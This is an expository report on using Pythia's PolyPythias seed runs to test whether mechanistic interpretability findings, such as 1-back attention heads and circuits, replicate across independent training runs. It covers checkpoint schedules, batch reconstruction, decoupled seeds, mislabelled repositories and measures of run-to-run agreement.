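# Pythia's repeated training runs as a test of whether interpretability findings replicate

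## Pythia, its checkpoints and its repeated training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behavior by finding the parts inside it that produce that behavior. Much of this research uses a few openly released language models. One of the most popular is Pythia, a family that the grass-roots research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The release included the training text and copies of each model saved at 154 points during training. In 2025, an extension called PolyPythias added nine more training runs at each of five small model sizes.

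The extra runs matter because most claims about the insides of language models come from a single trained model. A researcher finds that some part of it performs some job and publishes this as a fact about models of that kind. But training starts from random weights and goes through the text in shuffled order, so a second run of the same recipe might give the job to different parts or solve the task in a different way. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, which is the one model tested, from the procedure, which is everything that produced it: the architecture, the training data, the training objective and the scheme for setting the starting weights. Readers usually want to know about the procedure, but an experiment on one model supports a conclusion only about the artifact.

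Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that interpretability research has no clear principles for deciding when a finding from one model should hold in another.

### One head in one model

Pythia models are transformers that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Their parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model passes a vector (a list of numbers) from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Attention heads within each layer move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head divides a total attention of 1 among that token and the ones before it.

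Some heads put most of their attention on the token immediately before. Trott calls these 1-back heads, and scores each head on a text of $n$ tokens by its average attention to the preceding token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \cdots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_k$ is the share of attention that the head, at token number $k$, gives to the token just before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. Suppose a text has four tokens and a head gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the preceding token at positions two, three and four. Its score is 0.8. A head with no preference at all, spreading its attention evenly, would give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which averages to 0.36. On a text of 25 tokens the same indifferent head would score about 0.12, so the number means more on longer texts.

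A mechanistic claim attributes a particular job to a named internal part of a model, as in the invented example "Head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia-70M passes information from each token to the next one". A high score does not establish such a claim because, as Trott notes, the attention pattern is necessary for the function but not sufficient. Researchers often test further with ablation, removing or overwriting the head's output and measuring what the model loses.

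Other claims concern circuits, which are sets of connected components that supposedly carry out a task together. The best-known circuit joins a 1-back head, which attends to the previous token, to an "induction head" in a later layer. When a token appears for the second time, the two heads let the model predict the token that followed it the first time.

If a claim identifies an attention head by its number, that number won't carry over to another training run. The architecture treats the heads within a layer alike, so head 5 in one run has no special connection to head 5 in another, even when both runs use the same data. The layer might carry over, or only the rough depth, or only the fact that such a head exists. Claims about the residual stream have a similar problem with coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine independently trained 70M models and argues that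 their residual streams differ by something close to a random rotation. If so, a researcher who finds a direction in one run would have to apply that rotation before using the direction in another.

"Replicating" an interpretability finding can mean either of two checks. The first is to rerun the analysis on the same weights, perhaps with new code or prompts. This can expose a bug or a lucky choice of text, but it cannot show whether another training run would have produced the same head, because the weights come from a single run. The second is to repeat the analysis on independently trained weights.

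*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies attention heads that may help a model settle the meaning of ambiguous words. Its main analyses use one Pythia-14M model and one Pythia-410M model. The two developed in similar ways, which is encouraging, but they differ in size and each is a single run. An appendix applies the same procedure to nine more 14M runs at all 154 checkpoints (1,386 saved models), which helps show whether the finding holds across 14M runs or only in the one first studied.

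### The 2023 suite

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wanted models for studying training and scale, and treated performance as secondary. They could not find an existing family that combined public weights, public data, a known training order that was the same at every size, and many intermediate checkpoints. Among the families they surveyed, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints for every model, at 30, while BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2.

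The original Pythia suite had eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The training text was the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, computer code and emails. The suite had two models of each size, one trained on the standard Pile and one on a deduplicated version, which leaves out near-duplicate documents, for a total of 16 models.

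Every model trained for 143,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so each model trained on just under 300 billion tokens. That is a little less than one pass through the standard Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated version.

A checkpoint is the model as saved at a given step. The 154 checkpoints are:

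- step 0, before any training
- ten early steps, each double the last: 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512
- every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000

Pythia's checkpoints are very closely spaced at the start of training and then abruptly much further apart. In Trott's fitted curve, 1-back attention begins somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000, and the only checkpoint strictly inside that interval is step 1,000. Researchers can therefore tell roughly when the heads appear, but cannot watch them form in detail. EleutherAI also published the tools to reconstruct each batch, so researchers can look up exactly which text the model had seen by any checkpoint.

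Older papers may use different model names or an earlier version of the suite. In January 2023, EleutherAI renamed the models to reflect their total parameter counts, so the model previously called 19M is now 70M. In spring 2023, it replaced the preliminary suite ("v0") with a retrained one that used more uniform settings and added checkpoints before step 1,000.

The 14M and 31M models came later still, in November 2023. According to the copy of the project's README kept by ecosyste.ms, alignment researchers had asked for them so they could study how sparse autoencoders scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions. The documentation is inconsistent about the 14M model. The README lists it under the standard Pile, while the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* describes it as existing only in a deduplicated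 version.

The suite did not include repeated training runs. Biderman and colleagues explain in an appendix that they considered research on random seeds valuable but decided against it because doing it rigorously would be "ruinously expensive", with 25 seeds costing about 10 million dollars in computing. They thought one copy of each model would do more good for the same money.

Repeating the training runs would have been prohibitively expensive only for the large models. According to the Pythia team's hardware figures, training one model of every size takes about 136,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor made by Nvidia. Twenty-five such sets would take 3.4 million hours, so the cost estimate works out at about three dollars an hour. The 12B model alone uses more than half of the hours in each set, while the 70M model uses 510, well under one percent. Nine extra runs each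 at 70M, 160M and 410M would need roughly 36,700 hours, about half as many as a single 12B run.

### Earlier sets of repeated runs

Two sets of repeated language-model runs already existed when Pythia came out, and Biderman and colleagues point to both of them.

The MultiBERTs are 25 repeats of Google's language model BERT, each trained with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. Sellam and colleagues released all 25 finished models, but they released intermediate checkpoints for only five runs, with 28 for each. The set is therefore good for comparing finished models but much less useful for comparing how they develop during training.

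BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas Pythia and the GPT models predict each word from only the text before it. There is no obvious reason why a finding about attention heads in one kind of model should hold in the other.

One result from the MultiBERTs is a reason to be wary of relying on a first release. The original BERT scored within the range of its 25 repeats on most tasks, but it beat all of them on one benchmark and did worse than all of them on another. Sellam and colleagues caution that small differences in the training setup may explain some of this, since they could not reproduce the original recipe exactly.

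The other set is closer to Pythia. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million, each from a different seed. The project, called Mistral (unrelated to the French company), saved 610 checkpoints per run, about four times as many as Pythia.

The files came to 22 terabytes, so the team put only a small subset online at first and offered to send people the rest, possibly by mailing external drives. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page later gave public links to checkpoints of all ten models. These are a substantial resource for work on training dynamics, but they cover only two model sizes, with half as many runs per size as Pythia now has.

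A third set is much larger in scale. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. The runs use the same data order and differ only in their starting weights. This set would be excellent for interpretability, since a 7B model can do far more than any of the small ones. But Madaan and colleagues used it to measure how much benchmark scores vary, and the checkpoints were still not public when van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *PolyPythias*.

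### The PolyPythias release

Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the Pythia recipe at five small sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), where training takes little compute. They trained nine new models at each size. Each of these 45 runs has the full set of 154 checkpoints, for a total of 6,930 saved models ("about 7k" in the paper). With the one existing model at each size, there are ten runs per size and fifty in all, the number in the paper's subtitle.

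The new runs keep the code, settings and source text of the 2023 suite but change the training seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In these runs, the seed determines the starting weights and which pieces of text go into each batch together, and in what order.

In this report, "seed runs" means the nine new models at a given size, and "original run" means the model that EleutherAI released first. The original run used seed 1234 because that is the default in EleutherAI's training software, but the PolyPythias paper labels it "seed 0". Its name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face doesn't include a seed. For example, the original 70m model is pythia-70m, and the seed runs are pythia-70m-seed1 to pythia-70m-seed9.

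The model card for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* lists six further runs, all at 160M. Three differ from the original run only in the data seed, and the other three only in the weight seed. Researchers can use these decoupled runs to investigate which seed is responsible for a difference, because the 45 main runs don't separate the two. There are no decoupled runs at 70M.

The suite stops at 410M because of computing costs. Van der Wal and colleagues chose more seeds and more checkpoints over larger models, partly to help researchers who could not afford to train even a 410M model. The choice seems reasonable, but from 1B upwards Pythia still has only one run for each version of the Pile.

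Their own analysis covers benchmark accuracy, the linguistic information in the models' representations, and statistics of the weights. They found training largely stable across seeds, apart from two unusual 410M runs. They did not compare individual heads or circuits, but suggested that the release could be used to do so.

So far, the repeated runs seem to have been used far less than the original models. In 2026, the collection page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* showed about 577,000 downloads for the original 70M run and roughly 900 to 1,500 for each of its nine seed runs. Download counts are a crude measure, since automated tests can fetch the same model thousands of times. Still, a gap of several hundredfold suggests that most work on Pythia-70M uses only the original run.

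### The 70M model

The five model sizes with repeated runs are named for their total parameter counts, but they differ by a larger factor in the number of parameters outside the embeddings. In the table below, embeddings are the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back.

| Size | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Total parameters | Parameters outside embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
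| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 14.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 30.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 70.4 million | 18.9 million |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 162.3 million | 85.1 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 405.3 million | 302.3 million |

According to its model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* has 70,426,624 parameters, of which 18,915,328 are outside the embeddings. Nearly three quarters of the parameters are therefore in two tables, one that turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers and one that turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Most mechanistic claims are about the remaining 27 percent, which is spread over six layers of about 3.2 million parameters each.

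Each layer of the 70M model contains eight attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. In Pythia, the heads and the feed-forward block run in parallel on the same input, whereas in many transformers the feed-forward block runs after the heads and can use their output. Only later layers can use a head's output, so a chain in which each component uses the previous one's output can contain at most six components, one per layer.

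The 70M model has 48 attention heads and 960 pairs of heads in different layers. The 410M model has 384 heads and more than 70,000 such pairs. A researcher looking for two-head circuits can therefore test every pair at 70M in all ten runs, but would probably need a shortcut at larger sizes.

The computing demands are also small. Training a 70M model took about 16 hours on 32 A100s, but researchers don't need to repeat the training. At two bytes per parameter, each model's weights take up about 140 megabytes, so all 1,540 checkpoints from the ten runs total a little over 200 gigabytes, about a hundredth the size of the Stanford collection. Trott used a 2022 Mac laptop to measure 1-back attention in nine seed runs at each of four model sizes, with 16 checkpoints per run.

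The smaller Pythia models are not very capable. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Biderman and colleagues report 18.5 percent accuracy for the 70M model, 32.8 percent for the 160M and 70.5 percent for the 12B. If a model cannot perform a task, it has no working mechanism for that task to compare across runs, so some of the more interesting claims cannot be tested on the smaller models.

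## Which training data can be matched between runs

The ten 70M runs use the same training procedure and differ only in its random choices. The table shows what stays the same from run to run.

| Part of the recipe | Across the ten 70M runs |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Same: 6 layers, 8 heads per layer, residual stream of 512 numbers |
| Source text | Same: the standard Pile |
| Tokenizer | Same |
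| Training code | Same: GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training library |
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | Same: rises to 0.001, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that |
| Tokens per step | Same: 2,097,152 |
| Length of training | Same: 143,000 steps |
| Starting weights | Different |
| Batch composition | Different |

The factors in the last two rows change together, so if two seed runs differ internally, nobody can tell from those runs alone which change caused the difference.

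The seed runs differ in the training sequences themselves, not only in their order. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that GPT-NeoX shuffles whole documents before it packs them into sequences. It joins the shuffled documents end to end and cuts the result every 2,048 tokens, regardless of where documents begin or end.

If documents A, B and C have 1,500, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens, their order determines how they are split between training sequences. In the order A, B, C, the first sequence holds all of A and the first 548 tokens of B, and the second holds the rest of B and nearly all of C. In the order B, C, A, the first sequence holds all of B and the first 1,048 tokens of C. A model trained on the first order never processes the two pieces of B together, while a model trained on the second processes B whole but C in two pieces.

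No sequence or batch in one seed run has a counterpart in another. Researchers can still match documents, or passages short enough that they are unlikely to be split between sequences. A 100-token passage has about a 5 percent chance of being split in any given run.

### Equal amounts of training

The simplest control is to compare runs at the same step, when each has processed the same number of tokens and reached the same point in its learning-rate schedule. This is enough for many questions, such as whether a kind of attention head appears at about the same time in all ten runs.

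Two runs at the same step may have trained on different text, because each run draws its documents in its own random order. Biderman and colleagues give the size of the standard Pile as 334 billion tokens, and each run trains on just under 300 billion. At step 1,000, a run has processed 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the corpus, so only about 0.6 percent of one run's text also appears in the other's. The overlap grows to 31 percent at step 50,000 and 90 percent at the end of training.

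Duplicated text raises these figures somewhat. Removing near-duplicates shrinks the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so well over a third of the standard version is extra copies.

The small overlap in early training data is useful for testing mechanistic claims. Trott's 1-back heads appear around step 1,000. If they appear on the same schedule in runs that share so little text, the cause must be something found in nearly any few billion tokens of the Pile, or something about the architecture and the optimizer, rather than a particular document.

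### Rebuilding a run's batches

For a tighter control, researchers can work out exactly which text a run used at each step. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* provides the necessary index files, in ten folders named seed0 to seed9. Each folder contains three lists:

- a document index, which gives the shuffled order of the documents
- a sample index, which gives the place where each sequence starts
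- a shuffle index, which gives the order in which training uses the sequences

To rebuild a batch, a researcher looks up its 1,024 positions in the shuffle index, finds where those sequences start, and copies the tokens from the Pile. The batch for step 50,000 occupies positions 51,198,976 to 51,199,999, counting from zero.

The file sizes provide a partial check on this. At four bytes per entry, the shuffle index lists about 162 million sequences, or 332 billion tokens, which is close to the stated size of the standard Pile. A run uses 146.4 million of these sequences, so about one in ten goes unused, and the seed determines which. The document index has room for about 210 million entries, which is consistent with the account that documents are shuffled individually.

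The index files for one seed take up under 3 gigabytes, but the tokens take up roughly 670 gigabytes. EleutherAI distributes one version of the tokens in 30-gigabyte pieces as *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*.

It is unclear whether the pre-shuffled Pile is the right version to use with the seed folders. The card for the index files recommends it, but the model card by van der Wal and colleagues instructs users to download the Pile and tokenize it themselves. The model card's advice looks safer. According to the blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, the pre-shuffled Pile is a single continuous stream with no document boundaries, so an index of 210 million separate documents does not seem to belong with it. A mismatch might produce no error message, only readable text that was not used in the run at that step. One way to detect a mismatch is to look up some entries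 in the document index and check that each one points to the start of a document.

The file names can also cause confusion, because they contain "seed 1234" in all ten folders. Only the folder name identifies the seed, so once a file is copied out of its folder, its name doesn't show which seed it belongs to.

The index files also don't record which of the Pile's 22 sources a passage came from. A member of the Pythia team explained on GitHub that tokenizing the Pile discarded those labels. A researcher who wants to know how much computer code a run had seen by step 10,000 would have to classify the text again.

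Pietro Lesci, a PolyPythias author, publishes the training data for the deduplicated original runs in a more convenient format on Hugging Face, under the account pietrolesci. This release does not cover the seed runs.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to confirm a reconstruction by retraining pythia-70m-deduped from step 0 and measuring the distance between the retrained weights and the released ones. At step 2, the distance was 0.00 for both the standard and the deduplicated Pile, so a replay of one or two steps would be useless as a test. By step 128, the deduplicated Pile gave a smaller distance, 3.89 compared with 5.06 for the standard Pile.

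The same test is very poor at detecting the order of the data. Retraining on the pre-shuffled, deduplicated Pile in two different orders gave almost equal distances, 3.89 and 3.93, though at most one of those orders can be the original. Retraining on the ordinary deduplicated Pile, which is the right corpus in a different format, gave 5.14, slightly worse than the wrong corpus. So the test can provide evidence for one data file over another, but it cannot confirm that a researcher has recovered the exact batches.

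None of the retrained models matched the released weights bit for bit. They were trained on different hardware, and computers round sums differently when they group the terms differently. Rounding is therefore a third source of variation between runs, along with the starting weights and the batches. No published 70M run repeats both seeds exactly, so the size of the variation from rounding is unknown.

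### Runs that have and have not met a passage

Differences in data order also allow a kind of natural experiment. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream that responds to an obscure place name, and suspects that it comes from one document in the Pile. At a given step, some runs have already trained on that document and others have not. If the direction exists only in the runs that have, the document is much more likely to be its source.

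At step 50,000, a run has processed 35 percent of the tokens it will ever process. This suggests that 3.5 of the ten runs would have met a passage that occurs once in the corpus. The correct figure is a little lower, because no run gets through the whole corpus:

$$p = \frac{50{,}000 \times 2{,}097{,}152}{334 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.31$$

By step 50,000, an average of 3.1 of the ten runs have trained on the passage. By the end of training, the average is 9.0, and only about a third of such passages have appeared in the training data of all ten runs.

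These are averages over many passages. At step 50,000, the number of runs that have trained on a given passage is between two and four about 70 percent of the time, and no run has trained on about one passage in forty. A researcher should look up the actual steps in the index files. The best checkpoint for an even split is around step 80,000, when on average five runs have trained on a passage and five have not.

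The method works only for rare text. If a passage occurs in $k$ separate documents, the chance that a run has met at least one copy is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table gives the expected number of runs, out of ten, that have met the passage at least once.

| Copies in the corpus | Step 1,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

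If a passage has ten copies in the corpus, almost no unexposed group is left by step 50,000. The seed runs use the standard Pile, which includes near-duplicates, so a researcher has to search the corpus for other copies before treating a passage as unique.

The shuffle randomly determines which runs train on a passage early, as a coin flip would assign patients to a treatment, so those runs do not differ from the rest in any other systematic way. They still differ by chance in their starting weights and in the other data they have trained on. Comparing three runs with seven also gives a small sample, so results for one passage will be noisy. Pooling hundreds of passages would be much more convincing, because each passage divides the ten runs differently.

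If seed 3 trained on the passage at step 49,500, a researcher can use the checkpoints at steps 49,000 and 50,000 to measure how seed 3 changed, then subtract the average change in the runs that did not train on the passage in that interval. This removes both the gradual changes that all runs go through and any constant difference between seed 3 and the others.

The effect of training on the passage could fade, so it may matter whether a run trained on it recently or long ago. Biderman and colleagues found that in the original models, a sequence's place in the training order did not affect whether the model memorized it. That is mildly reassuring, although reciting a sequence word for word is different from having an internal feature for it.

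### The same seed at other sizes

The original Pythia models saw the same data in the same order at every size from 70M to 12B. It would be convenient if runs with the same seed number also matched across sizes, so that pythia-70m-seed3 and pythia-410m-seed3 had trained on identical batches.

Models of different sizes that share a seed probably trained on the same batches. The index files have one folder per seed and no separate folders for the different sizes, and the settings recorded in the file names (number of sequences, sequence length) are the same for all of them. Neither the paper nor the model cards state this outright, but it can be checked easily with the training logs, which Van der Wal and colleagues have made public for all their runs. Some batches are harder to predict than others, so if two models trained on the same batches, the small bumps in their training losses should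 line up.

If runs with the same seed number used the same data order at every model size, researchers can compare sizes with the training text held fixed. For example, the two unusual 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss, while the smaller models with the same seed numbers were not outliers. If the data order was shared, the text alone was not enough to cause the spikes.

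The starting weights cannot match across sizes, since a larger model has more of them. The learning rates also differ, at 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.0003 for the 410M. A third-party note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that the 6.9B and 12B configurations omitted a setting for the starting weights, so those two models began from a different distribution from the rest.

### Separating the two seeds at 160M

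The six decoupled runs at 160M are the only released Pythia models that vary the starting weights and the batches separately. Three use a new data seed, and the other three use a new weight seed.

Including the original run, four models share their starting weights and four share their batches. If a measurement varies a lot in the first group and little in the second, the batches matter more than the starting weights. Researchers have already used these runs to study attention heads.

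The four models that share starting weights can be compared head by head. Head 5 begins training with the same weights in each of them, so it makes sense to ask whether it ends up with the same function. In ordinary seed runs, which start from different weights, head 5 of one model has no connection to head 5 of another.

Four runs per group give only a rough idea of the variation, though. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the one calculated from four runs. To conclude that one seed matters more than the other, a researcher would need one standard deviation to be nearly four times the other, because smaller differences could easily be due to chance. These runs can therefore reveal a dominant seed, but they cannot reliably estimate what percentage of the variation comes from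 each seed.

There is another difficulty, which is that the two seeds might interact. A set of starting weights might put a certain job in layer 2 with one data order and in layer 3 with another. A simple model of a measurement $y$ for data seed $d$ and weight seed $w$ is

$$y_{dw} = \mu + a_d + b_w + c_{dw}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_d$ is the effect of the data seed, $b_w$ is the effect of the weight seed, and $c_{dw}$ is whatever depends on the particular combination. To measure an interaction, researchers need runs that change both seeds, using the same new data seed and the same new weight seed that appear separately elsewhere. The six decoupled runs never change both.

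The ordinary seed runs might fill the gap. They change both seeds at once, so if the numbering is consistent, pythia-160m-seed1 is the missing corner of a square:

| | Original starting weights | Weight seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original batches** | pythia-160m | pythia-160m-weight-seed1 |
| **Data seed 1** | pythia-160m-data-seed1 | pythia-160m-seed1 |

Suppose an attention head scores 0.80 in the original run, 0.75 with only the data seed changed, and 0.60 with only the weight seed changed. If the effects simply add up, changing both should give 0.55. A score of 0.70 would mean that the combination contributes 0.15, apart from noise. In symbols, with 0 for the original seed, the quantity is

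$$y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

Seeds 2 and 3 would supply two more squares. Three squares would be much better than none, although all three use the same original run, so an oddity in that run would affect all of them.

EleutherAI's documentation does not confirm that the seed numbers match across runs in this way. The weight seeds are easy to check because every run has a checkpoint from before training. If pythia-160m-weight-seed1 and pythia-160m-seed1 have identical weights at step 0, they share a weight seed. To check whether pythia-160m-data-seed1 and pythia-160m-seed1 trained on the same batches, a researcher could compare the bumps in their training losses.

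There are no decoupled runs at 70M, so a researcher who sees variation among the seed runs can only guess that it divides between the two causes roughly as it does at 160M. Six new runs would fill this gap. One 70M model takes 510 A100-hours to train, so the six would need about 3,100 hours, or roughly 9,000 dollars at the price implied by EleutherAI's 2023 estimate. Another three or four runs that change both seeds would also let researchers measure the interactions.

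### Mix-ups in the records

All of these controls assume that a model's name correctly identifies its training data. For Pythia, this is mostly but not always the case.

The most common mistake is probably to treat pythia-70m-deduped as one of the ten runs. Much interpretability work uses this model, which was trained on the deduplicated Pile, but the seed runs all use the standard Pile. Someone who finds a circuit in pythia-70m-deduped and then looks for it in the seed runs has changed the corpus as well as the seed. If the circuit is there, it has survived both changes, but if it is missing, either change could be the reason. Looking in pythia-70m first, and only then in the seed runs, tests the two changes separately.

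Runs on the two corpora have also covered different shares of their text at the same step. At step 50,000, a run on the deduplicated Pile has covered about 51 percent, compared with 31 percent for a run on the standard Pile. The deduplicated run finishes its first pass at around step 98,700.

*Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that the repositories named pythia-14m and pythia-31m contained models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026, when EleutherAI moved those models to new addresses ending in "-deduped" and put standard-Pile models in their place. As evidence, the note cites evaluation files from July 2024 for "seed 0" at both sizes. The files identify the exact version of the model that was evaluated, and that version is now in the history of the deduplicated repositories.

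Other details also fit a renaming. The PolyPythias collection of van der Wal and colleagues now lists pythia-14m-deduped and pythia-31m-deduped where the original 14M and 31M runs should be, as expected if the collection followed renamed repositories. An old page for EleutherAI's *pythia-14m* showed 20 likes. The deduplicated repository now has 30, while the repository currently named pythia-14m has 5 and was last updated on 27 February 2026, according to *pythia-14m*, a listing by the software company DEV.co. The likes seem to have moved with the original model to the deduplicated repository.

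EleutherAI's documentation is less consistent with the note. The model card for pythia-14m-deduped matches the note on that model's training data, but its claim that the 14M model has no other version is hard to reconcile with the separate pythia-14m repository. The project's README, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, listed both small models under the standard Pile, with deduplicated versions planned. Most likely, the README was wrong about the old models and the card's claim is out of date. The swap very probably happened as the note describes.

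If so, some of the published PolyPythias results at 14M and 31M mix differences in seed with differences in training data. The measure of agreement between seeds would be the most affected, because van der Wal and colleagues calculated it by comparing each seed run's answers with those of seed 0. At the two smallest sizes, every comparison would be between a standard-Pile model and a deduplicated one, so the true agreement between seeds could be higher than the published figure. Comparing the nine seed runs with one another would avoid the problem, and so would using the current standard-Pile model as seed 0.

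The difference in corpus may also affect work by others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) moved from one 14M model to nine 14M seed runs. If the first model was pythia-14m, its replication also changed the training corpus. The 70M, 160M and 410M comparisons are not affected, because their original runs used the standard Pile.

Despite its name, pythia-2.8b-deduped may have been trained on the standard Pile. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tested this by restarting training from the released step-0 weights and comparing the two corpora. In every setting that allowed the comparison, training on the standard Pile came closer to the released model. With 16 GPUs, for example, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. For pythia-70m-deduped, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected from its name.

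The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which may be slightly generous. The 70M tests showed that changing the file format can change the distance as much as changing the corpus, so the standard Pile could in principle have come closer for a reason other than mislabeling. But the consistency of the result and the control's expected outcome make the mislabeling more likely than not. A comparison with the preliminary v0 models also supports it, though its author describes that comparison as extremely noisy.

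The standard 2.8B model had a different fault. Some of the files in its repository were copies of the deduplicated model at the same step, and others held nearly the same final weights at every checkpoint. Anyone who used the copies to study the effect of deduplication would have been comparing the deduplicated model with itself. EleutherAI was fixing the files when the post appeared. The deduplicated 70M model passed the post's test, which is reassuring for research at that size, but the post did not test the standard 70M model.

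Some v0 models, from before the 2023 retraining, have misleading step labels. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models trained for 71,500 steps with batches of about 4 million tokens, but EleutherAI doubled the step numbers on their checkpoints to match those of the other sizes. A v0 160M checkpoint labeled "step1000" has had only 500 updates. The labels can be used to compare models by tokens processed, but not by number of updates. The v0 70M model already used batches of 2 million tokens, so its labels are correct.

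A correct name and step may not fully identify a file. According to EleutherAI's model cards, the default download is exactly the step-143,000 checkpoint. For pythia-70m-deduped, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* found that the default download and that checkpoint had identical weights in one file format but different files in the other, perhaps because of a later conversion. This may be harmless, but in the 2.8B case, two files in one repository held quite different models. Researchers comparing runs should record the repository's version identifier and the file they loaded, along with the name.

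## How much the runs differ in general

At each size, the ten runs reach similar benchmark scores but often answer individual questions differently. These differences are a baseline for any comparison of heads or circuits, because two finished models that disagree on more than a third of their answers would be unlikely to match in every internal detail.

### Accuracy and agreement

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, every model did about as well as random guessing. The other four were ARC-Easy and SciQ, which test science questions, PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and LAMBADA. On these, larger models did better, and the ten runs at each size mostly had similar scores throughout training, apart from the two unusual runs at 410M.

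Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers. If two models each get 45 out of 100 questions right, they could have all 45 in common or none. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance.

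Agreement between each seed run and seed 0, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. On a test with four equally popular answers, this corresponds to giving the same answer on about 78 percent of questions at the peak and 63 percent afterwards. For the 14M and 31M models, the true agreement may be higher, since seed 0 probably trained on a different version of the Pile.

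The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Models at step 1,000 are only starting to beat chance, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all begin by choosing the same wrong answers.

The same study compared each checkpoint with the final model from the same run. At step 10,000, kappa was also about 0.5, so a finished model agrees with its own step-10,000 version about as much as with a finished model from another seed.

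The runs varied much more on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which are small or contain poor questions. An interpretability measure could have similar flaws, so a large spread across seeds may come from the measure rather than the models.

### Differences in the predicted probabilities

A multiple-choice test records only the answer that a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that each model gives to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

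$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two runs give to token $s$. The divergence is zero if the runs make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both runs prefer the first token, so a multiple-choice test would count this as agreement, but the divergence is 0.31.

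Fehlauer and colleagues used five seed runs at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. They found four phases:

- **Up to about step 16:** the runs are similar because they all give nearly equal probability to every token.
- **Steps 16 to 256:** the runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is, without yet using context.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000:** the runs diverge sharply as they start to use context, even though each of them is getting better at prediction.
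- **From step 2,000:** the runs slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The smallest models barely reconverge, and finish training about as different from one another as they were at the start. Runs agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they end up further apart than they were before training. A researcher who studies how a 70M model handles obscure names is therefore studying a case where the runs differ most.

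In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) emphasize the similarities instead. They tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large corpus, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. Together these explained up to 98 percent of the variance, with the best fit early in training, when word frequency dominates. They explained at least half of the variance at every checkpoint after the first hundred or so steps.

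Training went through almost identical phases across seeds. The influence of word frequency rose first, then fell as the influence of five-word sequences grew, and then both leveled off. Smaller models remained more dependent on word frequency.

The two studies are compatible, because runs can follow the same broad statistics of English and still differ in the behavior those statistics don't explain. Fehlauer and colleagues also point out that correlations can hide differences. Two models that rank words identically but with different confidence would have a correlation close to 1.

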